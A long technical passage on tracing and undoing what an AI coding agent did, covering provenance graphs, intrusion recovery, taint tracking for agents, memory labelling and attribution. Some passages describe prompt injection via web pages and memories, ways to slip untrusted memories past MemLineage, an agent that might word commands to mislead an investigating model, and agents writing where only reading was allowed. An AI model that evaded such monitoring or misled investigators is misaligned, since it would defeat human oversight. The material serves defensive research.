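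In a separate test that repeatedly started programs and wrote, read and renamed files, Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%. The 0.2% increase was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

Agent-Warden keeps its marks only in memory, so a restart erases them all. The kernel may also drop its cached record of a file when memory runs short, which erases that file's mark. In the test, a separate service read a marked file about 77 seconds into the recording, long after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden still linked the read to the agent. But a library that the agent put in the package cache might need to keep its mark for days. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks on disk with the files, which would use more time and space. Agent-Warden also misses changes made through mapped memory and the asynchronous requests described earlier.

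The exit rule, by contrast, marks too much. Suppose the developer types *cat notes.txt* in a terminal to look at a file the agent wrote. When *cat* ends, the developer's shell gets a mark, and so does every program the developer starts from that terminal afterwards. If the original parent has already ended, the mark may go to *systemd*, the process that starts most of the machine's services, and then to every service it starts afterwards. Cui and colleagues chose the rule to avoid losing short-lived processes, and they acknowledge that it creates false connections.

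### Dependency explosion

Suppose a process reads 100 files and then writes 100 others. The log doesn't show which input went into which output, so each output could depend on any of the inputs. That makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible dependencies. If the process was converting images one at a time, only 100 of those dependencies are real.

Times would help if the process alternated between reading and writing. The first output could then depend on one input, the second on two, and so on. The total would be

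1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050,

which is still about 50 times too many. The false dependencies also multiply along a chain, because the next process may read several of these outputs and write more files. This is dependency explosion.

A long-running agent is a severe case. Its process may stay alive for all 48 hours, starting every command and receiving its output. If it runs 2,000 commands, each could depend on all those before it, which gives 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 possible dependencies. An investigator who wants to know which web page led the agent to delete a folder may have to consider everything the agent had read by then. Some of the dependencies are real, because the model's context can carry text from one command to another.

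A forward search marks all of the agent's commands anyway, so the explosion happens instead in other long-lived programs that read the agent's output. If the build service is a single process that reads the agent's commit in hour 1, every program it builds in the next 47 hours gets a mark, including those for other projects. Agent-Warden has no rule for removing marks, so they accumulate for as long as its memory lasts. A file keeps its mark even if the developer replaces all its contents with a clean copy.

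Connecting each output only to the input closest to it in time can identify the wrong source. Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, tried this on a staged attack in which the Firefox browser downloaded a malicious program. The closest connection before Firefox saved the program was to Google. Firefox had queued the request to save the file, and 21 unrelated connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the saving of the file.

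### Splitting programs into units

Lee and colleagues' solution, BEEP, divides a long-running process into units. The researchers examined 94 long-running Linux programs, including web servers, email programs and text editors. All of them spent most of their time in a loop that waits for a request or a user's action and then deals with it. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit and assumes that an output depends only on inputs in the same unit, unless it detects data moving between units.

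BEEP finds the loops by monitoring the program during training runs. It also looks for places where one unit leaves work in memory for another, as when Firefox queues a file to save. BEEP then modifies the program to log the start of each new unit and any work passed between units. It ignores memory that almost every unit uses, such as a shared buffer for log messages, because tracking that memory would connect all the units again.

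The researchers staged three attacks and compared BEEP's graphs with those from an ordinary system-call log:

| Task | Ordinary log | BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a malicious program back to an email | 51 processes, 15 files, 251 connections | 10 processes, 2 files, 6 connections |
| Find what an intruder affected | 348 processes, 512 files | 4 processes, 1 file |
| Find which secret file leaked and where it went | 2 processes, 11 files, 38 connections | 2 processes, 4 files, 1 connection |

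BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made logs 12.28% larger on average. When the researchers picked 100 files at random from a day's recording and traced each one back, BEEP's graphs were on average 13.5 times smaller.

The second task in the table is the closest to investigating an agent. The intruder had edited the shell's history file to hide what had happened. Every shell the user opened later read this file, so an ordinary forward search marked everything the user did in those shells. BEEP removed these connections because it found no data moving from the unit that read the history to the units that started programs. This was correct here, but if the user had used the up-arrow key to rerun a command the intruder had left in the history, the connection would have been real, and BEEP would probably have missed it.

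Lee and colleagues acknowledge that BEEP can miss connections that never came up in training, but they consider this unlikely. When they repeated the training for five programs with much smaller sets of examples, they could still trace every case they tried. However, Ma, Zhai and colleagues report in *MPI* that BEEP failed on Firefox because they had not used the "Go back" button during training. BEEP's chain broke at a page where the user had clicked many links and gone back each time, so they had to add an example of going back and retrain BEEP.

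MPI avoids training by having someone who knows the program label the data structures that represent its tasks. In Firefox, a task might be a browser tab, and on a file server it might be one user's connection. The compiler, which needs the program's source code, then inserts code to report task switches wherever they occur. For Firefox, 36 labels led the compiler to insert this code in 6,867 places. For the programs that Ma and colleagues list, including Firefox, their trial runs reached fewer than 20% of these places, so a method that relied on those runs would have missed most of them.

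Ma and colleagues tried MPI on 13 attacks from earlier research and found the source of each one, using a quarter as many units as BEEP on average. In another case, an administrator had accidentally let users of a file server read classified files. BEEP's graph of the case had 962 points, while MPI's had 224 when each connection was treated as a task and 78 when each user was treated as one, which made it much easier to see who had downloaded what.

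MPI still relies on correct labels, and it could miss a real connection if two tasks share data in a way that nobody has labelled. If a program has not been prepared for BEEP or MPI, both treat the whole process as one unit. This keeps every dependency that the system-call log would have shown but does not reduce the dependency explosion. Software that a coding agent writes and runs would normally fall into this group.

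BEEP suits the build service better than the agent program, because one project's build rarely uses another's data unless they share a cache. The agent program's main loop calls the model, carries out a tool call and starts again, but the model usually receives the results of earlier tool calls too. Treating each pass through the loop as a separate unit would therefore remove real connections along with the false ones.

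### Logging only what leaves a program

ProTracer (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) combines units with taint tracking, which marks data by origin and passes the marks on. When a unit reads a file or receives data, ProTracer adds the source's marks to the unit in memory without logging the event. When the unit writes a file or sends data, ProTracer logs the event with all the marks the unit has collected. If a unit receives data from sites X and Y and then saves a file, the log entry lists both sites, and any unit that later reads the file gets both marks.

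ProTracer produced about 13 MB of log data per day in tests that lasted more than three months, under 1.28% of what BEEP needed. It slowed servers by less than 7% on average and ordinary programs by less than 5%.

Ma and colleagues report that this loses no precision compared with logging every event. They compared ProTracer with BEEP, which finds units in much the same way, so both can miss the same connections. ProTracer's log is also a poor record of what an agent read. If a process opens a private key and then ends without writing or sending anything, nothing causes ProTracer to log the read. An investigator deciding whether to replace the key needs that event, though one tracing what the agent's output affected may not.

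### Letting a language model choose what to follow

Another way to deal with a huge graph is to follow only the most promising arrows. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose them. It starts from a security alert and works backwards towards the attacker's way in. At each step, the model fills in a prepared database query, reads the results and selects at most three events to follow. SherAgent stores these events in a tree so that it can return to another branch if one leads nowhere.

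The model can also use text that an ordinary search ignores. In one case, a downloaded archive contained a text file that somebody had renamed as a Python script and run. The log had no record of Python running the script, so a conventional search stopped there. SherAgent found the renaming in the text of a command and traced the script back to the download.

The researchers compared SherAgent with the language-model tool that a large internet company already used and with three conventional research systems. They chose 125 alerts with gaps in the log and 50 with complete logs, and ran both language-model tools three times on each. SherAgent identified the attacker's entry point 92.2% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the company's tool and 28.5% for DepImpact, the best of the conventional systems.

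Almost all of SherAgent's advantage over DepImpact came from cases with incomplete logs. DepImpact found the right answer in all 50 cases with complete logs, and SherAgent found it in 48 to 50, but DepImpact failed in all 125 cases with incomplete logs. The scoring was lenient toward DepImpact, because Li and colleagues counted conventional systems such as DepImpact as successful even if they gave wrong answers alongside the right one.

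The researchers also tested 25 alerts that nobody could solve from the available data. In each trial, SherAgent invented an answer for two or three of these, and the company's tool did so for 17 to 22. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had picked alerts on which the company's tool was known to have invented an answer. SherAgent's results were consistent across the three trials in 88.5% of cases. An investigation cost less than $0.10 and took under four minutes.

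SherAgent doesn't try to keep every true dependency. If an agent's library had reached ten other programs, following three of them might be enough to explain an alert, but the owners of the other seven would also need to know that theirs were reached. SherAgent can also add arrows that aren't in the log, which it labels "potential correlation". These are useful leads, but an investigator shouldn't count them as recorded events. If the suspect is itself an agent, it may have written some of the file names and commands that the model reads, and could have worded them to mislead the model.

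The safest way to use any of these methods is to keep the full graph. An investigator can begin with the objects that BEEP, MPI or SherAgent picks out and treat the rest as possible effects until there is evidence to rule them out. ProTracer doesn't allow this because it never logs the events it discards.

### Undoing what the search finds

The same graph can help repair a system. Restoring yesterday's snapshot would remove the agent's changes, but also everything the developer has done since. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool that tries to undo only the changes that depend on an attack.

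Taser records system calls and takes snapshots of the filesystem. After an attack, an administrator provides a suspicious file, process or connection and an early estimate of when the attack began. If the suspicious object is a result of the attack rather than its source, Taser searches backwards and lists possible sources for the administrator to choose from. Taser then searches forward and marks everything that depends on the choice. To repair the contents of a marked file, it takes the snapshot version and repeats the recorded changes up to the point in the record where the file was marked.

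Any change after that moment is lost, even a legitimate one. Suppose the snapshot is from hour 0, the developer edits *parser.py* in hour 2, the agent edits it in hour 3, and the developer edits it again in hour 10. Taser would keep the hour 2 edit and discard the other two. If the forward search had marked the developer's shell, the developer's changes to other files could be lost too.

To limit this, the administrator can choose a more optimistic policy that ignores some kinds of dependency, such as reading certain log files. Taser then keeps more of the legitimate work but may leave some of the attack's effects in place. It may also have to keep a legitimate file in a folder that it would otherwise remove. Taser can resolve conflicts over file names and permissions automatically, but the administrator still has to choose the sources and the policy.

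A later paper on Taser, *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, explains that the system works well when an attack happens in a single session and affects little of the machine. An agent that has worked for 48 hours in the same repository as the developer is nearly the opposite case.

Kim, Wang and colleagues built Retro at MIT and describe it in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. It repairs more of the legitimate work than Taser does, by reversing the unwanted action and then repeating the legitimate actions that it had influenced. If the agent had changed a compiler setting before the developer built a program, Taser would discard the program, while Retro would restore the setting and build the program again.

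In *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, Kim reports that Retro handled ten attacks with minimal work from the user. Two were real, two were invented as a challenge, and six came from earlier research. The recording this required slowed programs by 35% to 127% and used 4 to 150 GB of disk space per day, so the example run would need 8 to 300 GB. Someone still has to decide which action was unwanted, which is harder when an agent has made thousands of mostly useful changes.

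Rerunning a program works best when it does the same thing each time, as a compiler usually does. But if a second agent has read the first agent's file and acted on it, rerunning the second agent could produce different changes, and somebody would have to review them all.

None of these tools can take back data that has left the machine. Taser can restore a file that the agent altered, but it can't delete a copy of a private key from a stranger's computer or recall an email that someone has read. Kim's thesis describes "compensating actions" for such external effects. These respond to an effect without reversing it, for example by replacing the leaked key or sending a correction.

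More may be possible when both machines belong to the same organisation. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) extends Retro's method to attacks that spread between computers. DARE has to follow dependencies from one machine to the next and repair the network connections between them, but the paper describes only an early prototype. The developer might be able to install such a system on both the virtual machine and the build service, but not on the cloud provider's computers. For the storage buckets, the developer would have to replace the token and restore any older copies that the provider had kept.

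## Following effects through a model's context and memory

A system-call log can show that the agent program received a web page in hour 2 and wrote *parser.py* in hour 3, but not whether anything on the page affected the file. Taint tracking is meant to determine this by following the data. Researchers developed it for values inside ordinary programs, and it is much harder to apply to text that a language model reads and rewrites.

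### Marks on values inside a program

A taint tracker marks data that arrives from a chosen source, such as a file of passwords. Its propagation rules determine which new values inherit the mark. For example, the sum of two numbers gets the marks of both. At a sink, such as a network connection, the tracker checks whether outgoing data has a mark.

The rules have to deal with two kinds of influence, which this short program contains:

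```
key = read("keys.env")
copy = key
if key starts with "A": flag = 1
```

Suppose *flag* starts at 0. The first line marks *key*, and the second passes the mark to *copy*. Nothing copies the key into *flag*, so a rule that follows only copying and arithmetic leaves *flag* unmarked. But anyone who sees that *flag* is 1 knows how the key begins. This is an implicit flow, in which marked data determines which branch runs, and the branch sets another value. A program could copy an entire 256-bit key into 256 unmarked flags by testing each bit this way.

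A stricter tracker could mark every value the program assigns inside such a branch, but it would still miss the case where the key doesn't start with "A". The third line then assigns nothing, but anyone who sees the unchanged 0 can still learn something about the key. To catch this, the tracker has to mark everything the branch could have changed, and in a large program the marks soon cover values that have little to do with the key.

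TaintDroid, the classic system of this kind, doesn't follow implicit flows. In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) describe how it tracks private data across a whole Android phone while apps are running. In 2010 they used it to monitor 30 popular apps and found that 20 potentially misused private information. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by 14% in the 2010 version of *TaintDroid* and 32% in the 2014 version.

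Marks can also get lost when a program uses a marked value to look something up. Suppose a keyboard driver receives a marked key number and finds the matching letter in a table. The table isn't marked, so the letter isn't marked. Pointer tainting fixes this by marking whatever a program finds at a marked address. Slowinska and Bos argued in *Pointless Tainting?* (2009) that pointer tainting creates the conditions for false positives, and that most ways of limiting it are impractical or make it worse at detecting attacks. They concluded that it is fundamentally unsuitable for automatically detecting software that steals private data, such as a program that records keystrokes.

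*Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that many of these objections apply to analysing malicious software, but not to the technique's main use, which is stopping attacks that corrupt a program's memory. This reply is little help to an investigator tracing where an agent's data went, because that task is closer to analysing malicious software.

### What changes when marked text reaches a model

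A language model's context is all the text it receives before producing its next output, including instructions, its own earlier outputs and tool results. The model uses the whole context to calculate each new word, so following marks through that calculation would mark everything after the first marked word. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) get the same effect without looking inside the model, by giving each output the combined marks of everything in the context. This rule is sound, meaning it misses no influence that passes through the context, but it also marks outputs that the marked text didn't affect.

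Another approach is to search the agent's later outputs for text copied from the source. The table compares both approaches on ten turns of the example run. In turn 3, the agent reads a web page that offers a routine for reading dates and warns that home-made date code is unreliable. Because the example is invented, we can specify which turns the page influenced.

| Turn (invented) | What the agent does | Did the page influence it? | Marks everything afterwards | Matches copied text |
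|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the developer's instructions | no | no | no |
| 2 | Reads *parser.py* | no | no | no |
| 3 | Opens the web page | source | source | source |
| 4 | Runs the existing tests | no | yes | no |
| 5 | Pastes the routine into *parser.py* | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | Writes a note about date code in its own words | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | Deletes *old_dates.py*, which the page never mentions | yes | yes | no |
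| 8 | Lists the folder | no | yes | no |
| 9 | Corrects a spelling mistake named in turn 1 | no | yes | no |
| 10 | Commits the changed files | yes | yes | yes |

The sound rule marks seven turns, although the page influenced only four of them. Matching copied text finds turns 5 and 10 but misses the paraphrased note and the deletion. The deletion is an implicit flow, like *flag* in the short program, but no line of code shows where the branch was.

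The sound rule becomes less useful as the run gets longer. Suppose each turn has an independent 1% chance of bringing marked text into the context. The chance that the context is still clean after n turns is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% after ten turns, 37% after 100 and almost zero after 1,000. Replacing the older part of a long context with a summary, as many agent programs do, doesn't help, because the model writes the summary from marked text.

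### CaMeL: deciding the steps before reading the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. That model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values for the program to use. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its origin and checks the labels against a policy before every tool call.

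Suppose the developer asks for whichever version of a library a web page recommends. The program might be:

```
page = fetch(address)
version = ask("Which version does this page recommend?", page)
write("requirements.txt", version)
```

Hidden instructions on the page could make *version* wrong, but they can't add a fourth line that sends the private key to a stranger. An investigator could also tell from the program that the page affected only the contents of *requirements.txt*.

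This guarantee depends on correct labels, a suitable policy and an interpreter without serious bugs, but not on how well the models resist malicious instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an analysis of how companies could use the design, warns that the restricted Python still has features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow. For example, exceptions let an error redirect the program, which creates an implicit flow if a marked value caused the error. The analysis suggests a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

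The CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The design would suit most of a coding agent's work less well, because the agent can't plan how to fix a failing test until it has read the error message. It would need a new plan after almost every result, and each new plan would depend on what it had just read.

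### FIDES: labels on data and tool calls

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes but hides marked data from it where possible. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Anything based on untrusted data is also untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

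When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks whether adding it would make the context's label more restrictive. If so, it stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents.
- It can have a separate model answer a question about the contents in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and read only that answer.
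- It can open the variable, after which the context and everything later take on the variable's label.

Before each consequential tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow an email only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it, or only if every recipient may read the contents.

Costa and colleagues prove that labels and policy checks of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly into anything an outsider sees. The outsider might still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Preventing that would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the system needs correct labels on incoming data.

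The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacks, mainly with GPT-4o. Policy checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 without defences to zero. But the researchers had labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a real system would also have to label the fields correctly without knowing the attacks.

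The completion rates without attacks show how costly it is to mark everything:

| Setup | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, whole context marked, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, but GPT-4o often failed to use the variables properly in the travel tasks. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model.

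Many of the remaining failures in banking came from tasks where the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked these tasks, as intended, because the file was untrusted. Coding agents routinely follow instructions from files, for example when they build a project using the steps in its documentation.

### FLOWSH: labels on shell commands and files

CaMeL and FIDES both need to know what a tool call will do, which is hard to predict for a shell command. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, who include several of the FIDES researchers, solve this by watching the command run. FLOWSH uses eBPF to see which files the command opens and sends its network traffic through a program that records which servers it contacts. The command's label is then

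L(command) = L(context) ⊔ L(files opened) ⊔ L(servers contacted),

where ⊔ combines labels by the same rules as in FIDES. FLOWSH holds the command's file changes in an overlay until they pass the policy or the user approves them. It then saves the label with each changed file's inode. If another session opens the file a week later, its command inherits the label, even if the machine has restarted.

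FLOWSH deliberately marks too much. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and each file a command opens also marks the files the command has already written. If records arrive too quickly, FLOWSH pauses the command to catch up. If it still loses a record, it assumes that the command may have read any file. Lost records therefore add extra marks rather than leaving gaps as they would in an ordinary system-call log.

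The researchers tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office-style tasks and the 89 shell tasks in Terminal-Bench. They compared it with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe:

| | FLOWSH | Permissive sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Office-style tasks completed | 88% | 96% |
| Approvals per completed office-style task | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed | 68% | 78% |
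| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 0.4 | 9.7 |

A program that never made a mistake gave the approvals, so these results don't show how well people would decide. When nobody was available to give approval, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks that reached the model. It completed all 18 office-style runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

FLOWSH increased total task time by 17% to 34%. It also ends every background process when the command that started it finishes, which caused 21 failures in Terminal-Bench. An agent that needs to keep a test server running for two days would have the same problem.

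### NeuroTaint: estimating influence afterwards

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which blocks nothing. It works through the log of a finished run and estimates which outside text influenced which tool calls. For each pair, it looks for evidence in this order:

1. The tool call contains a unique string that NeuroTaint added to the source when the agent read it.
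2. The source and the tool call share enough of the same text in the same order.
3. A program that compares texts by meaning finds the two similar enough.
4. A single passage of the source is similar enough, even though the whole document is not.
5. A language model judges that the agent would not have made the same call if the source had contained nothing relevant.

NeuroTaint's first check requires it to be in place during the run, so an investigator who starts afterwards can use only the other four. Only the fifth check is likely to find the deletion in turn 7. That check is one model's prediction of what another would have done, and Cai and colleagues caution that its confidence score isn't a calibrated probability. NeuroTaint therefore offers no guarantee comparable to those of CaMeL or FIDES. It also assumes that the log is complete, including the model's written reasoning and everything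 it stored or retrieved.

To test it, the researchers built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside text is meant to influence a tool call, and in the other half the text and the call are both present but unconnected. The researchers ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and counted it as flagged if a detection tool flagged at least three of the runs.

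| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with influence | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Influence on a decision, with no text carried over | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| All without influence | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Same topic but no influence | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint raised 203 flags, of which 187 were correct, a precision of 92%. It found 187 of the 200 real cases, a recall of 93.5%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

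This comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES does its own job. FIDES is meant to stop a risky call before it happens, so it should flag any call that untrusted text could have reached, but TaintBench counts this caution as a false alarm. Also, 40 of FIDES's 92 misses came from four frameworks in which it flagged nothing, which suggests a problem connecting it to those frameworks. Cai and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

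NeuroTaint's recall is also hard to interpret for newer models. It fell to 55% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, partly because stronger models may refuse a suspicious action. TaintBench labels each scenario by its design, so it counts a missing flag as an error even if the agent ignored the malicious text.

NeuroTaint's precision would probably be lower in a real investigation, because far fewer than half of all pairs would be connected. Suppose a log has 10,000 pairs of sources and tool calls, and the source influenced the call in 100 of them. At TaintBench's rates, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 792 (8%) of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. Most of its false alarms on TaintBench came from the 14 scenarios where the texts shared a topic. Its false-alarm rate may be higher in the example run, where nearly everything the agent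 reads and writes concerns the same repository.

### MemLineage: labels on stored memories

Many agents save notes, or memories, for later sessions. If an agent summarises a web page in its own words, the note looks like the agent's own knowledge when another session retrieves it. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system of the same name that gives every memory a digital signature from its writer and a list of parents, which are the earlier memories that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly it influenced the new memory.

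A new memory gets the least trusted label among its parents whose weight is above a threshold, τ. MemLineage refuses a sensitive action, such as a payment, if the memories behind it have an untrusted label. Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain of memories starts with an untrusted one and every weight along it is above τ, the last memory is also untrusted. The proof is simple because each memory passes its label to the next, but getting the weights right is hard.

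Suppose a language model estimates the weights, and its estimate falls by 30% at each step: 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22. With a threshold of τ = 0.3, the untrusted label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. By default, a memory with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted, so the fifth successive summary of a web page would be trusted. Another setting avoids this by giving every retrieved memory a weight of 1, which amounts to going back to marking everything.

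Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage mainly on scripted attacks, where the outcome is the same every time. It stopped all three kinds, while signatures alone stopped one. They also ran a small test with live models in which an untrusted document could lead to a harmful email in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to send the email in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage, no email got through, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%. Writing a memory took about 0.2 milliseconds, excluding any call to a model that estimates weights.

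The researchers also found ways around their system. An agent can save a memory without listing its untrusted parent, or an attacker can lower that parent's weight below the threshold. Stricter settings stopped both but also blocked an email the user had asked for in an earlier session.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that any label based on a memory's content or recorded history is vulnerable, because an attacker can change both. The agent may summarise the untrusted text, a trusted tool may repeat it, or several planted documents may appear to confirm each other. In Louck's system, TMA-NM, a memory's label depends on the channel the memory came through. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, and it can cause a sensitive action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the important value or the user approves that exact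 action.

An automatic check of a small model, with three memories and at most two sessions, found no violation in any of its 3,270 possible states. In tests with eight AI models, attacks of these kinds succeeded up to 68% of the time against versions of earlier defences and never against TMA-NM. The guarantee assumes that every channel has the correct label. TMA-NM also requires information about what went into each summary, so, like MemLineage, it needs a record of the context from when the agent wrote the note.

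### Following the agent's own output

These systems mostly track whether untrusted text influenced an agent. After the 48-hour run, the developer may instead want to know what the agent's notes, code and summaries influenced in other sessions and agents. The propagation rules still work if the agent's output is the source. FLOWSH lets users define their own labels, so a label could list runs. A file based on work from runs 12 and 15 would then have the label {12, 15}. Kim and colleagues didn't test such labels. With MemLineage, an investigator could start from every memory the agent signed and follow the parent links forward.

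Suppose the agent saves its note about date code in a memory that other agents share. Nine days later, a second agent retrieves the note and rewrites a billing program. The note's signature shows who wrote it, and a record of the retrieval shows that the second agent received it. But MemLineage has no link to the billing program, because the program isn't a memory. A system like FLOWSH could supply that link if the second agent's context carried the note's label.

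Security labels would need changes to track an agent's influence, because security systems remove or ignore them once something seems safe. If the developer reviews and approves the agent's commit, it may be reasonable to trust the code, but the agent still wrote it. Similarly, a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an attacker's instructions, yet it could decide whether another agent deletes a folder. The record of influence therefore has to be separate from the trust label, and approval should not erase it.

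Labels can also disappear when data moves between systems. FLOWSH keeps them in the filesystem's extended attributes, which Git doesn't store, so a file the agent commits reaches other machines without its label. Putting the run's identifier in the commit message would still link the file to the run. An agent can also affect other systems through a request that seems only to read, because the server can store the address the agent asks for. Kim and colleagues mention that OpenAI agents with read-only web access wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents.

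A defence can stop an attack by breaking the chain at any one point, but an investigator who misses one note may also miss everything that other agents based on it. Marking every note that a session writes after retrieving a marked one avoids this, but the marks spread quickly through a shared memory. If 5% of the stored notes are marked and a session retrieves ten at random, the chance that it retrieves at least one marked note is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Once 20% of the notes are marked, the chance is about 89%.

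Sound marks are therefore most useful early, while they can still rule sessions out. If the records are complete and a session received nothing with the run's mark, the agent's output didn't influence it through those channels. An investigator could use a tool like NeuroTaint to decide which of the remaining sessions to examine first, while keeping the rest listed as possible effects.

Checking whether the second agent had good reasons for its change doesn't show what caused it. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a decision from events that influenced it, and point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The billing program may also have needed rewriting anyway, even though the second agent rewrote it because of the note. None of the benchmarks in their survey tests a complete chain of this kind, and TaintBench's 30 scenarios that span sessions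 or agents start from outside text, not from an agent's own work.

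## Deciding which agent or person caused a change

An investigator can know what changed, when, and which process changed it, and still not know which agent or person caused the change. To find out, the investigator has to trace the change to a process, the process to a tool call, the tool call to an agent or sub-agent, and that agent to whoever gave the instruction. System-call logs mostly cover the first step. Other programs record the rest, often without a shared identifier.

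### Five changes with no clear author

Suppose a settings file in the developer's repository changed. The audit log gives the developer's user number, but the agent's processes have the same number, so the log can't show whether the developer or the agent changed the file. Process ancestry, the chain of parent processes above a given one, usually can, because an editor the developer opened doesn't descend from the agent program. Ancestry doesn't help if the agent runs inside the editor, because the same process then saves both the developer's edits and the agent's. Git's history may not help either. Git takes a commit's author from its settings, so a commit by the agent carries the developer's name unless someone has changed those settings. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that running agents under a person's local account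 undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it.

Sub-agents can be harder still to tell apart, because several may run inside the same process. When that process edits a file with a built-in tool, the kernel log has the same process number whichever sub-agent asked for the edit. Only the transcript can show which one it was, and only if the agent program labels each tool call with the sub-agent that made it.

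Agents may also share a credential. If three agents upload libraries to the package cache with the same password, the cache's log lists one account for all of them. The log may include network addresses, but these don't distinguish between agents that share a machine.

Another process may run the agent's code long after the agent has stopped. If the agent schedules a job, *cron*, the system's scheduler, starts it, so the agent program isn't among the job's ancestor processes. The build service runs the agent's commits under the service's account, possibly on another machine.

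The cloud provider has the least information about who is acting. Its log might show that somebody used the token to overwrite a file in a storage bucket, but one of the developer's scripts could have used the same token. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that in such cases the service can observe the action but not the model session behind it, while the company that hosts the model has logs of the session but can't observe the action.

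Chocron and colleagues propose linking an agent to the account running it with a canary, a distinctive piece of text placed where the agent will read it. The model's host then finds the account by searching its logs from a narrow period for that text. They report near-perfect detection when nobody tries to evade it. The method works only if the model runs on a vendor's servers and the agent is still reading new material, so it can't identify the author of a change if the agent has already stopped.

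### Matching a tool call to a process

Suppose the transcript lists call 812, a request to run *make test* at 14:02:10. The kernel log lists process 5530, which started *make* a tenth of a second later. Neither record contains the other's number, so someone has to work out that the call led to the process.

When the agent program starts a process, the kernel returns the new process's number. The program could write that number in the transcript beside the call. It should also write the start time, because Linux reuses process numbers. Without this record, a matching tool has to guess from indirect clues.

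The monitoring tool in *AgentSight* uses eBPF to read the model's responses after the agent's machine has decrypted them, and to record what the agent's processes do. It then combines three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent program.
- **Timing:** the action comes within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command from the response also appears in the system call.

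A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

Ancestry can't distinguish sub-agents that share a process, and timing is weak evidence when several sub-agents are busy at once. Suppose six sub-agents each receive a model response every ten seconds on average, at random times. When one of them starts a command, the chance that at least one of the other five has received a response in the previous 500 milliseconds is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.5/10), or about 22%.

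A command's arguments can change before they reach the program. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 47,828 shell calls from the Windows sessions of six developers. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. A tool that matches processes by the exact text of a command could miss a process whose arguments were altered, although most shorter and simpler commands would arrive unchanged.

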